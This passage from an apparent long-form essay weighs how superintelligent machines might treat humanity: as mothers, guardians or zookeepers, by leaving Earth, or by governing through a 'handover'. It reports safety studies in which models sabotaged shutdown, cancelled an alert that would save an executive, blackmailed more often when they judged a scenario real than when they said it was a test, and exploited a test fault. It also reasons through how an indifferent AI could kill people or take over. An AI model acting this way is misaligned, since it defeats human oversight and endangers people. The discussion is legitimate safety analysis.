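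A superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself and delete its maternal instinct. Hinton argues that it would not want to, just as a mother might like to sleep through her baby's crying but would not want to lose the instinct, because she knows that her baby would suffer. This works only if the machine already values the baby's safety enough relative to its own free time. As an invented example, suppose it values the baby's safety at 100 units and each free hour at 1 unit. With the instinct, the baby is safe with probability 0.99 and the machine gets 2 free hours, for a total of 101. Without it, the baby is safe with probability 0.5 and the machine gets 10 free hours, for a total of 60. The machine keeps the instinct because it judges the change by its current goals. If it valued the baby's safety at only 10 units, the totals would be 11.9 with the instinct and 15 without, so it would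 delete the instinct.

Hinton's argument shows that machines that cared strongly about people would keep caring, but not how to make them care in the first place. By the same reasoning, a machine mistakenly built to want people to be calm rather than well would resist correction just as firmly. Hinton claimed only that most of the machines would keep the instinct to care. He relies on them to protect people from the rest, so the caring machines would have to stay stronger than any that stopped caring.

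Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected at the same conference. ABC17 News reports that she called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her point stands even if the machines are excellent mothers. A baby can get her nappy changed by crying, but she can't refuse a vaccination or choose where the family lives. She can influence her mother but can't set goals, and Chin and colleagues count setting goals as part of control. Real babies grow up and start making these decisions, but under Hinton's arrangement people never would, because the machines would always be far more capable than they are.

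Harrison Dupré objects that the idea of a maternal instinct has weak scientific support. Many mothers feel no immediate bond with a newborn, and research suggests that the bond often develops with time. Hinton had acknowledged that mothers also respond to social pressure. If parents can learn to care, a machine might learn too, so the objection partly supports Hinton. But maternal care also depends on circumstances, which is a bigger problem for his argument. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy documented mothers in many societies who abandoned newborns when food or help was short. A superintelligence would probably not be short of much, but it might find another use for the resources people consume.

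Hinton has kept to the proposal since. Zhao (2025) reports that Hinton admitted the heads of technology companies would probably resist it, because they assume that humans must stay in charge. At a Toronto conference in 2026 he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, which adds that he has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In October he told a festival in Tenerife that people should think of AIs as mothers rather than assistants. He complained that companies put too much effort into winning the race and too little into making machines that are safe to live with, as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports. The day before, The Telegraph had published an interview in which he said humanity would be "toast" unless AIs cared about people. IBTimes UK's *AI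 Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method of making them care. Hinton also told The Guardian that people might have been better off never developing AI, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

### Guardians, zookeepers and pet owners

Machines could look after people without treating them as parents or babies. The physicist Max Tegmark described several such arrangements in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In one, an AI openly runs the world as a benevolent dictator. It divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as art, religion or pleasure, and people can move between them. But everyone lives under surveillance, and nobody may build a rival superintelligence. In another, a "protector god" hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It intervenes only in ways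 that let people feel in charge, so it allows some suffering it could prevent. In a third, a "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and hate it.

Elon Musk recently repeated his long-held view that superintelligence will leave the human race "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report quoted on the blog thezvi.

Another physicist, Garrett Lisi, expects no affection. In his essay for Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, he argues that machines will take over corporations as boards delegate more to them. The first superintelligent machines will be expensive to run, he argues, so they will have to earn money by pleasing customers. Lisi thinks they will cater to people better than people do, "at least for a while". He worries more about superintelligent governments, which write their own laws and compete through taxation, deception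 and war.

Jack Williamson's 1949 novel *The Humanoids* is the classic story of machines that care for people without limits. Its robots exist to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. When obedience and protection conflict, the robots put protection first, so they take away everything dangerous and drug people who remain unhappy. Harris describes the result as a perfect nanny state.

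| Arrangement | Who decides | What people may refuse | Whether it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother (Hinton) | The machine, prompted by human distress | Whatever it thinks they can safely refuse | Only if the machine stops caring |
| Open guardian (Tegmark) | The machine sets the rules; people choose a sector | Any particular sector, but not the rules | Not by human choice |
| Hidden guardian (Tegmark) | People, except where the machine secretly steps in | Nothing that they don't know about | Not by human choice |
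| Zookeeper (Tegmark) | The machine | Very little | When the keeper loses interest |
| Pet owner (Musk) | The owner | Small things, such as a meal or a walk | When the owner chooses |
| Machine-run companies (Lisi) | The machines, within existing laws | Any product | When the machines no longer need customers |
| Robot servants (Williamson) | The robots | Nothing that the robots think would keep them safe | Not by human choice; rebels in the novel try and fail |

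Of these writers, only Lisi expects the machines not to care about people, yet the people who buy from his companies can refuse the most. They can refuse because the machines need their money, so this freedom lasts only as long as that need. Williamson's robots, which care the most about people, permit them the least. How kindly a machine feels towards people is therefore a poor guide to how much it lets them decide.

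Human guardianship is safer than any of these because someone else can end it. A California court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in 2008, which gave her father and others control over her money and much of her life. In 2021 she persuaded a judge, who had authority over her father, to end it. Nobody would have that authority over a superintelligent guardian unless people had set up a second machine to hold it.

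Zookeepers and pet owners also care about different things. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in the European breeding programme. The zoo was looking after the giraffe population, and a machine that valued humanity in the same way might treat individual people no better. Pet owners often love the individual animal, but breeders have changed dogs over centuries to suit their owners. A machine that kept people as pets could breed them to be easier to please, and their descendants might be content with that.

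### Whether current models care about people

Researchers have tried to measure how much today's models value human welfare, as a good mother must. They have also tried to measure how far the models accept human authority, which a machine needs to do if people are to be able to switch it off.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the answers to fit a score to each outcome. In the simplest version of this method, if a model chooses A over B 84% of the time, A scores one standard deviation above B. The scores implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which bears on whether they would accept human authority. But a forced choice makes a model rank things it might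 otherwise treat as equal, and the outcomes were hypothetical. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that minor changes in method can greatly change the results of surveys like this.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how models behave in simulations. In the most extreme one, an executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs. The scenario was extremely contrived, as the researchers acknowledged, but the results show that training had not made human life an overriding concern for these models.

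Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research tested whether models would accept human authority to shut them down. They gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reports that some models sabotaged the shutdown even when told not to interfere with it, in up to 97% of runs in some set-ups. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the experiment and suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested complied. This suggests that those models had resisted shutdown mainly to finish the task, but Russell's coffee robot also disables its switch to finish its task.

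All these tests have a weakness that Hinton calls the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker whose vehicles ran more cleanly during emissions tests. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it does at other times. *Agentic Misalignment* provides some evidence of this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model could therefore pass tests of maternal care by acting caring only when it detects a test.

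Ordinary use is harder to fake, but the failures there are subtler. In the rare severe cases that Sharma and colleagues found, Claude often agreed with users, who may well have taken this for kindness.

### Loving children also take over

Even if machines loved people as good children love their parents, people could still have no say over their future. Suppose an 84-year-old man has had two falls and wants to go on living alone. His daughter loves him and is convinced he would be safer in a care home. If she has the legal power to decide and uses it, he goes to the home whatever he says. She may well be right that he would be safer, but he has no more influence over where he lives than people have over their future under the kind ruler in the earlier example.

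English law gives him some protection, even from a well-meaning daughter. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make his own decisions, and it forbids anyone to treat him as incapable merely because a decision is unwise. If the family disagree, the Court of Protection can settle the matter. These rules work because doctors and judges understand his situation at least as well as his daughter does. But a superintelligence might consider most human decisions as unwise as living alone after two falls, and no doctor or judge could check whether it was right.

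The law also lets him prepare while he can still make decisions. He can sign a lasting power of attorney that names the child he trusts most and limits what she may do, and he can cancel it if she disappoints him. Once he can no longer make decisions, he can't cancel it himself, and how he lives depends largely on whether he chose the right child.

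## If superintelligences ignored humans or left Earth

Some writers expect superintelligent machines to ignore humans, roughly as people ignore plankton, and a few expect them to leave Earth altogether. A machine could leave people in peace without caring about them, as long as it wanted nothing that they need.

In the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a supercomputer to plan its wars. The machine loses interest in strategy, lectures visitors on humanity's shortcomings, and eventually stops speaking to them. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), people fall in love with their computers' operating systems, which then leave together for somewhere no human can follow. The World of Weird Things blog post *when machines won't need us anymore* suggests that something similar may be the most likely outcome, with the machine retreating into a virtual universe.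 But that universe would still need physical chips and electricity, so the machine would have to move away from people or stop them from cutting its power.

### The case for leaving

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who co-invented a type of neural network long used for speech recognition, has argued for years that clever machines will go to space because nearly all resources are there. He also expects machines to be interested mainly in other machines, much as children are in children their own age. He thinks they might study life on Earth closely for a while but would lose interest once they understood it.

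In a 2015 essay, *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*, the Croatian software entrepreneur Zeljko Svedic argued that species mostly fight over resources they both need, and that machines would need few of ours. The bias in his title is the assumption that machines will want what people want. Machines have no use for air or soil. Polar cold would help to cool them, a vacuum is good for making electronics, and solar panels work best in constant sunlight. A panel in space that always faces the Sun collects roughly five times as much energy in a year as one in a sunny desert. A machine that does not age could also make a voyage of several hundred years.

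Fighting people would also be risky for the machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war had a 1% chance of destroying the machine, and that winning would increase its resources by one part in a billion. Its expected loss would be about ten million times its expected gain, so it would do much better to build on Mercury instead.

### How small Earth's share is

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so by the time it reaches Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with an area of π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius. The share of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts is therefore

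π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. That is still about 174,000 terawatts, while people use about 20 terawatts from fuel and electricity.

Earth holds only about 0.2% of the mass of the planets. Jupiter has 318 times Earth's mass, and the Sun has about 330,000 times. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. This weakens the case that superintelligences could leave Earth without harming people, because a machine looking for energy and matter beyond Earth would find most of it in the Sun, which people also need.

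### Why a small cost is still a cost

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replied that being able to spare Earth easily would not make a superintelligence want to. He imagined machines building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures nearly all its light. Leaving a hole so that Earth still got sunlight would reduce the energy they collected by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, is about $77, and he will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

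Nate Soares had made a related argument a year earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Defenders of departure often ask why a machine would bother with Earth when there is so much more elsewhere. Soares replied that it could take both the Sun and Earth's living things, as long as harvesting the living things yielded more energy than it used. All living things together store only roughly as much energy as the Sun emits in a twentieth of a millisecond, but even a gain that small may be worth taking.

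The machine would also start out on Earth, where the power stations and chip factories are. People have known for decades that asteroids contain enormous amounts of metal, but they still mine it on Earth because it is nearer. A machine might likewise use Earth's resources first, and it could do a great deal of damage before moving its industry into space.

The risk of war protects people only as long as they can threaten the machine. If the machine would have a probability *p* of losing everything in a war, taking Earth's sunlight becomes worth the risk once *p* falls below 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the machine kept growing in space, *p* might eventually fall that low.

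Some machines might want very little, just as some people stop working once they have a million dollars. Yudkowsky thinks this would not help for long, because one ambitious machine is enough to take the sunlight and companies have a reason to build ambitious ones. He also argues that training on ever harder problems makes models persistent, and his example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. Testers told it to break into a computer, but the target failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a second fault that let it control the system running the test, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret it was looking for. The incident supports his claim about persistence, but it doesn't show that a model would want more after finishing its task. His argument about companies is stronger, because a superintelligence that did little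 work would sell badly.

### How an indifferent machine could kill people

The baiji, a white dolphin that lived in China's Yangtze River, had almost certainly died out by 2006, when a six-week search found none. Fishermen caught baiji by accident in nets and on hooks meant for fish, and boats hit them, but nobody wanted to exterminate the species. A machine that ignored people could also kill them as a side effect of its industry.

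Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. If a machine economy began with the 20 terawatts that people use today and doubled its consumption every year, it would use about 1,900 terawatts within seven years. That much extra heat would warm Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, or roughly 3°C. In the thirteenth year, the waste heat would match all the sunlight Earth absorbs. By a simple calculation, the average surface temperature would then be nearly 70°C, even without the additional warming from water vapour. People could not live at that temperature, though many chips could still work.

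This would happen only if the extra energy came from a source other than sunlight falling on Earth, such as nuclear fusion or power beamed down from space. Ground-based solar panels add much less heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A machine might also move its factories off Earth when the heat started to affect them, but by then it could be too late for people.

Blocking sunlight would cool Earth. If collectors near the Sun cut off 2% of Earth's light, they would cool the planet about as much as doubling carbon dioxide would warm it. A complete Dyson sphere would end farming. Soares expects living things to freeze, and they would if the machines sent the energy away or dismantled the Sun. But if the machines used the energy inside Earth's orbit, they would have to give it off as infrared radiation. Earth might then stay fairly warm, but people would still starve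 because plants can't grow on infrared.

### Humans who could build a rival

Svedic assumes that people would be no more trouble to a superintelligence than insects are to us. But unlike insects, which have never built a human, people would have just built a superintelligence. Soares argues that they could build another, which might compete with the first. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people would therefore have a reason to get rid of them, even if it had no use for their land or sunlight.

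The risk that people would build a rival would give a superintelligence a much better reason not to ignore humans than Earth's sunlight would. If there were a 1% chance of a rival that took half of everything the first machine could otherwise have had, the expected loss would be 0.5% of that total, about eleven million times the value of Earth's share of the Sun's output.

The machine might not have to kill anyone to prevent this. It could destroy the few factories that make advanced chips and then watch for attempts to rebuild them. In the discussion under the essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI, argued that machines could assign several superintelligent police to each person using few resources compared with those needed to feed people. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than building a surveillance system they could never get around. He may be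 right, but if guarding people takes as few resources as Shulman believes, even a machine that cared about them only slightly might choose to guard them rather than kill them.

### Whether slight care would be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, wrote a long reply to Soares. He doubted that machines would be completely indifferent to people, though he did not dispute that a completely indifferent machine might kill them for their resources.

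Christiano estimated that killing people would gain a machine only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of this gain would come from saving time, since he guessed that keeping Earth habitable might slow the machine's expansion by about a month. Distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but this happens over billions of years, so a month's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of them. Even a very weak preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the machine to spare people. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature or treating fictional characters well.

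The Sun's output of about 380 trillion terawatts shows how far slight care could go:

| | Power in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that spends one part in a billion on people | 380,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A machine that spends one part in a trillion on people | 380 | 10⁻¹² |
| Light to grow food for 8 billion people, if crops store 1% of it | 80 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
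| The energy in that food (100 watts each) | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A machine that devoted a billionth of the Sun's output to people could supply more than twice the sunlight Earth receives now. A trillionth would be too little to light the whole planet but enough to light greenhouses that could feed everyone. So a machine could care about people enough to keep them alive but not enough to save the oceans and forests.

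Christiano and Soares disagree about what training is likely to produce. Christiano expects machines to have many messy preferences, as people do, and thinks at least one of those preferences could easily favour the civilization that made them. Developers reward models for treating people well, and the models learn from the writing of people who are mostly a little kind. He accepts that training could also work against kindness, because developers keep training a model as it gets cleverer, whereas evolution shaped people's instincts before they became very clever. If kindness lowered the model's scores, enough training might remove it.

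Soares thinks that making a machine care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something like humans. But people who love nature might still change it to suit themselves, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, a machine that was fond of something like humans might replace us with a version it preferred, which he counts as killing us.

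They therefore disagree mainly about whether a machine's weak preference would concern living people and what they want. Current models are some evidence for Christiano, since chatbots usually treat their users considerately. The simulation with the trapped executive is not clear evidence against Christiano, because the models there had a reason to get rid of the executive, and slight care only has to prevail when almost nothing is at stake. Neither observation is much evidence of what a superintelligence would want after changing itself many times.

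Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made similar arguments. Zack Davis complained that the Arnault comparison ignored Christiano's argument, and noted that Arnault has given tens of millions to charity. Another commenter suggested a better comparison, in which you found a company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and builds it into a giant. If you then asked him for a $77 pension so that you did not starve, he would probably agree. The writer Gwern replied that humans would be only one of many claimants, since a machine that gave us an Earth might have to give one to every earlier generation of machines too. But humans would be unusual among the claimants, because none of the others would exist without us.

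National parks are a more encouraging precedent. People protect about a sixth of the world's land in parks and reserves, while Earth makes up only 0.2% of the planets' mass. However, people have tended to protect mountains, deserts and other land of little value to farmers, and they manage the animals as they see fit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, warned that if a machine can pick up a faint human wish to protect the weak, it could also pick up a faint human enjoyment of power over enemies, and might then treat us in ways worse than death.

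Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, gives rough estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Assuming that misaligned machines have already taken power, it gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these imply about a 70% chance that the machines would have such a motive and that it would be enough, at least to prevent deaths from industrial growth. A small motive could fail because the machines were in a hurry, because several of them were racing each other, or because they never got round to acting on such a low priority.

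The overall estimate is that about half of the people alive would die, with roughly a 25% chance of extinction. Many of the deaths would come from the takeover itself. Christiano likewise thought people were more likely to die from conflict than from machines calmly gathering resources. One reader of the Redwood notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that the machines would care slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. Because the figures differ so much, the estimates are more useful for showing what matters than for predicting what would happen. A peaceful departure would depend heavily on whether the machines could avoid fighting each other, and people would have little influence over that.

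### Earth after the machines left

Even if a superintelligence left Earth without doing serious damage, its makers would probably still have a copy. A program can leave by copying itself to a spacecraft, and the original stays on the company's disks unless the program deletes it. The company would also still have the records of how it trained the machine, and its rivals would have machines nearly as good.

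If a superintelligence ignored humans or left Earth, people could build another, and some would want to. Yudkowsky imagines an OpenAI model that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider it a failure and build a new one. If each new superintelligence had an 80% chance of leaving quietly, the chance that five in a row would do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The first departure would give people more time, but they would be safe only if they used it to stop building such machines or to learn how to build one they could trust.

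People might also find it hard to manage without the machine. When Roman rule ended in Britain around 410, local leaders regained control, but the army that had spent Roman money there was gone. New coins stopped arriving, towns emptied, and within a few decades hardly anyone in Britain was making pottery on a wheel. A society that had relied on a superintelligence for medicine and electricity could fall much further, as people do in Stock's story when the superintelligence switches itself off. If the machine left after only a few months, people would probably recover quickly because they would still have their engineers and doctors.

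The departed machine might not let humans build a successor. A rival on Earth would have access to the Sun and might later compete for other stars. The further the machine had gone, the less a rival could threaten it, and with a long enough head start it might not care. But if it was worried, it could leave guards behind using very few of its resources. The guards would only have to stop anyone from finishing another superintelligence. They could do this without interfering with schools, courts or farms, or even letting people know they were there.

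People would then regain control over a great deal. They could set goals for their towns and countries, reach many of them, and change their minds. They would be in much the same position as the people in the earlier table whose machine defers to them but could stop doing so. They still could not decide how powerful a computer they could build, whether they could settle on other planets, or how much sunlight they received. Bales's example of people confined to Earth in a galaxy run by machines describes the same arrangement on a larger scale.

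The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, already live somewhat like this. They govern themselves, hunt and fish as they choose, and drive off visitors with arrows. India claims the island and forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometres of it. The islanders had no say in that rule and may not know it exists. But their independence depends on it, and India could change it at any time.

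Stronger parties change such rules when they find a use for something they had left alone. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877.

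## Whether rule by a benevolent machine would be a loss

The Sioux lost the Black Hills because the stronger party found a use for the land. A benevolent machine would not treat people that way, because it would care about them and keep its promises. Many people who work on AI regard rule by such a machine as one of the better outcomes still available. In the autumn of 2026 they were publicly debating this with others who thought people would lose something essential even if the machine were as kind as its makers hoped.

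### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave with a kind master illustrates what people might lose under a benevolent machine. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit supposes that the master never interferes, so the slave does as he pleases. Pettit rejects the view that freedom is the absence of interference, which would make this slave free. He thinks the slave is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he felt like it and nobody would stop him. Pettit calls this condition domination, which means that one party can interfere, at its own discretion, in choices that the other could otherwise make.

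A slave in this position has a reason to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit argues that the slave can't become free by charming the master or by learning to want only what the master allows. The second point would count against a machine that kept people content by shaping what they wanted, as breeders have done with dogs.

Only an agent can dominate, so a hurricane can't. A machine that has goals and chooses how to pursue them is probably enough of an agent. It is less clear that a benevolent machine could interfere in the relevant sense. A human master might change his mind, but engineers might build a machine whose kindness never changed. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely, so on their view a machine certain never to interfere would leave people entirely free. Pettit would reply that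 people would still live as they liked only because the machine wanted them to. This dispute has little practical importance with human masters, because nobody's kindness is that certain.

On Pettit's view, a superintelligence that nobody could restrain would dominate people from the moment it existed, even if it deferred to them on everything, as the machine in the earlier table does. This is awkward for opponents of machine government, because most of the loss would then come from building the machine, and letting it govern would add much less.

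A powerful helper doesn't always dominate the person it helps, though. In another of Pettit's examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with his choices but doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms and can end the arrangement. A machine government could likewise govern without dominating people if they set its terms and could end its rule.

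### Control as protection and control for its own sake

People want control partly to protect themselves against mistakes. Suppose a machine picks the better of two policies 99% of the time, people do so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would disagree about 21% of the time, and the machine would be right in about 96% of those cases. If people overruled it every time they disagreed, the better policy would be chosen 80% of the time instead of 99%. So a veto over ordinary decisions loses its value as protection when the machine becomes much better at making them.

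A machine with the wrong goals could predict the effects of every policy correctly and still choose badly. To protect themselves against this, people need to be able to tell what the machine is aiming at and remove it from power, but they don't need a veto over each decision.

Some people value control for its own sake, not only as protection. Manuel Quezon, who campaigned for Philippine independence from the United States, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Most people feel something similar about their own lives. A woman will usually want to choose her own husband even if her parents could choose a better one, because part of what she values in her marriage is that she chose it. People care much less about making their own decisions on interest rates or sewage treatment, so they could value control for its own sake and still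 gladly delegate a great deal.

Control is also not always good for the person being controlled. In *A New Control Problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm notes that controlling oneself is a virtue, but controlling other people is morally suspect. He argues that the more a robot resembles a person, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it. Valuing self-determination is therefore a good reason to want people to run their own lives, but a weaker reason to want them to command machines. Part of what humanity would lose under a machine ruler is the power some people have over others, and people who suffer under that power, such as prisoners in North Korean labour camps, would not miss it.

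### Whether a comfortable future could be a catastrophe

Philosophers usually define existential catastrophe by what humanity could have become. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By either definition, a catastrophe could leave everyone comfortable. If a machine fed ten billion people on Earth forever but never let them learn anything new or leave, most of what they might have done would be lost.

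A kind ruler who let people flourish is a harder case. Ord suggests that one simple way to measure humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. Suppose the best future people could reach by themselves is worth 100. If the ruler gives them a future worth 1, they have suffered a catastrophe. If the ruler gives them one worth 95, their potential has barely fallen, so they have not suffered a catastrophe even though they will never make another important decision.

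Both cases would qualify under the test that Sienicki and Sienicki proposed, because people permanently lose their influence in both. The two approaches would agree if only futures that people directed themselves could be among the best, since no ruler could then provide a future worth 95. Whether comfortable disempowerment is a catastrophe therefore depends on how much control is worth for its own sake, which the definitions can't settle. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could also include machines, so a splendid machine civilisation might fulfil that life's potential with no people left.

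### Handover and successionism

Successionists welcome that result. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) cites as an example the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who wrote that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She doesn't think the view is common.

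Supporters of handover also want machines in charge, but for the sake of people. Scott Alexander, who defended handover in an essay that autumn, complained that critics were treating people like him as successionist sympathisers. He thinks successionism is very bad and sums up what AI safety work exists to prevent.

Alexander thinks people resist handing government to machines because they see the state as the highest expression of a nation, and so want one of their own at the top. He prefers the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals reach their goals. On this view, it provides coordination, public order and redistribution, much as a company provides rubbish collection. If robots collected rubbish better than people did, towns would use robots. He sees no reason to treat legislators differently, or a president, whom people already call a public servant.

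The comparison leaves out an important difference between collectors and legislators. A town that hires robot collectors still decides what they should collect, and can replace them if they do it badly. Legislators decide what the public services should be and whose interests should give way when people disagree, and everyone else has to obey. If machines took over that job too, people would no longer be giving the instructions. Alexander's doubt that individuals would lose much is more convincing. In a country of 50 million voters, one person's vote almost never decides anything, so each citizen would give up a tiny share of a collective power.

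### From loyal soldiers to a godlike AI

Alexander's proposals for handover range from weak to strong. In the weakest, engineers would make machine soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. Like Dean Ball, he fears that a ruler with machines for workers and soldiers could seize power without anyone's support. Requiring the president to get the agreement of the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs would not be enough, because they could all seize power together.

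Alexander calls this Kemalist AI, after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. It could go wrong as it did in Turkey, where the army forced out elected governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, claiming to protect Atatürk's republic. After the first coup, the new regime hanged the prime minister. Soldiers who are loyal to democracy have to decide what counts as democracy. In Alexander's proposal, machines would decide, and nobody could overpower them if they got it wrong.

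In a stronger version, Americans amend their constitution so that an AI can run for president. Alexander asks readers to imagine a perfectly aligned Claude 10 running against four human politicians. It is cleverer than they are, can't lie, wants only to serve, and holds opinions closer to the reader's own. If that description is accurate, it is hard to explain why nobody should vote for it. But because the voters would still choose this president and could choose another four years later, the example supports electing a machine more than it supports giving up control.

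He also describes a parliament in which each citizen has an AI representative. Citizens would train their representatives by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a pundit they agree with and listing the exceptions. Each representative would vote as its citizen would if better informed and able to spend thousands of hours negotiating, and the citizen could override it at any time. This might give citizens more influence than they have now, provided that the representatives correctly predicted what citizens would conclude with better information. A citizen who always trusted the representative would never find out whether its predictions were right, like the driver in Oberman's model who stopped checking his directions.

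In the strongest version, which Alexander calls "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The AI would make every choice after that. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version.

### Handover in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan that includes a handover is *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario that six forecasters and researchers published in July 2026. They stress that it describes what they think governments should do and is not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote some of it, calls it a floor in *Introducing Plan A*, meaning that voters should expect any politician with a different plan to offer something at least as good.

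In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to temporarily stop developing new models, though people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that supervises AI development. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, AI research is public, and there is a balance of threats that the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", so no country or company can pull ahead unchallenged.

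The members then hold AI at about the level of the best human experts until 2040. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, machines do about 85% of all work by 2035, the economy doubles in a year, and the government pays each American a dividend of around $1 million a year. Researchers spend the next few years learning how to train honest, altruistic AI and how to verify that they have succeeded. People wait until then to let superintelligence develop and to transfer control of infrastructure and the armed forces to AI.

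The plan's great strength is its delay, which gives people time to learn whether a machine deserves their trust before they have to rely on it. But the plan does less to protect their freedom to refuse. By 2035 most people would be living on a government dividend, and the government would need very little of their labour. If they voted against the handover in 2040, they could not back up the vote with a strike, as workers can today. The plan partly compensates by spreading computers and robots among many countries, any of which might resist a handover it disliked.

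### Ball, Teslo and Klein

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that many people in the AI industry expect human primacy to end but rarely say so openly. He adapted the lecture for OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus*, a title that gave opponents of this view a name for it. Ball accepts that machines which held people in high regard might make them rich, but he still considers the end of human primacy unacceptable. He had written in September that no amount of discovery or economic growth would be worth sacrificing people's long-run autonomy.

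According to The Harvard Salient, a student publication that criticized the lecture, Ball said that people are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. He said AI systems might join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism".

An argument from history gets weaker as machines build more of the economy. If the economy doubled every year, as it does for a time in *AI 2040*, it would be 1,024 times larger after ten years, and people would have built about 0.1% of it. Inheritance might be a better basis for Ball's claim. Someone who inherits a farmhouse doesn't lose it to the builders who extend it, however large the extension. That analogy supports people's right to keep what they have, but it gives them a weaker claim to what machines build elsewhere.

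The Salient objected that Ball had not explained why humans are worth keeping in charge, and proposed virtue as the answer. It also thought his remedies would concentrate power. By its account, Ball wanted to restrict some knowledge of AI to a trusted few and considered nationalizing the industry. If that account is fair, he would protect people from domination by machines at some risk of domination by officials, which Alexander's loyal soldiers were meant to prevent.

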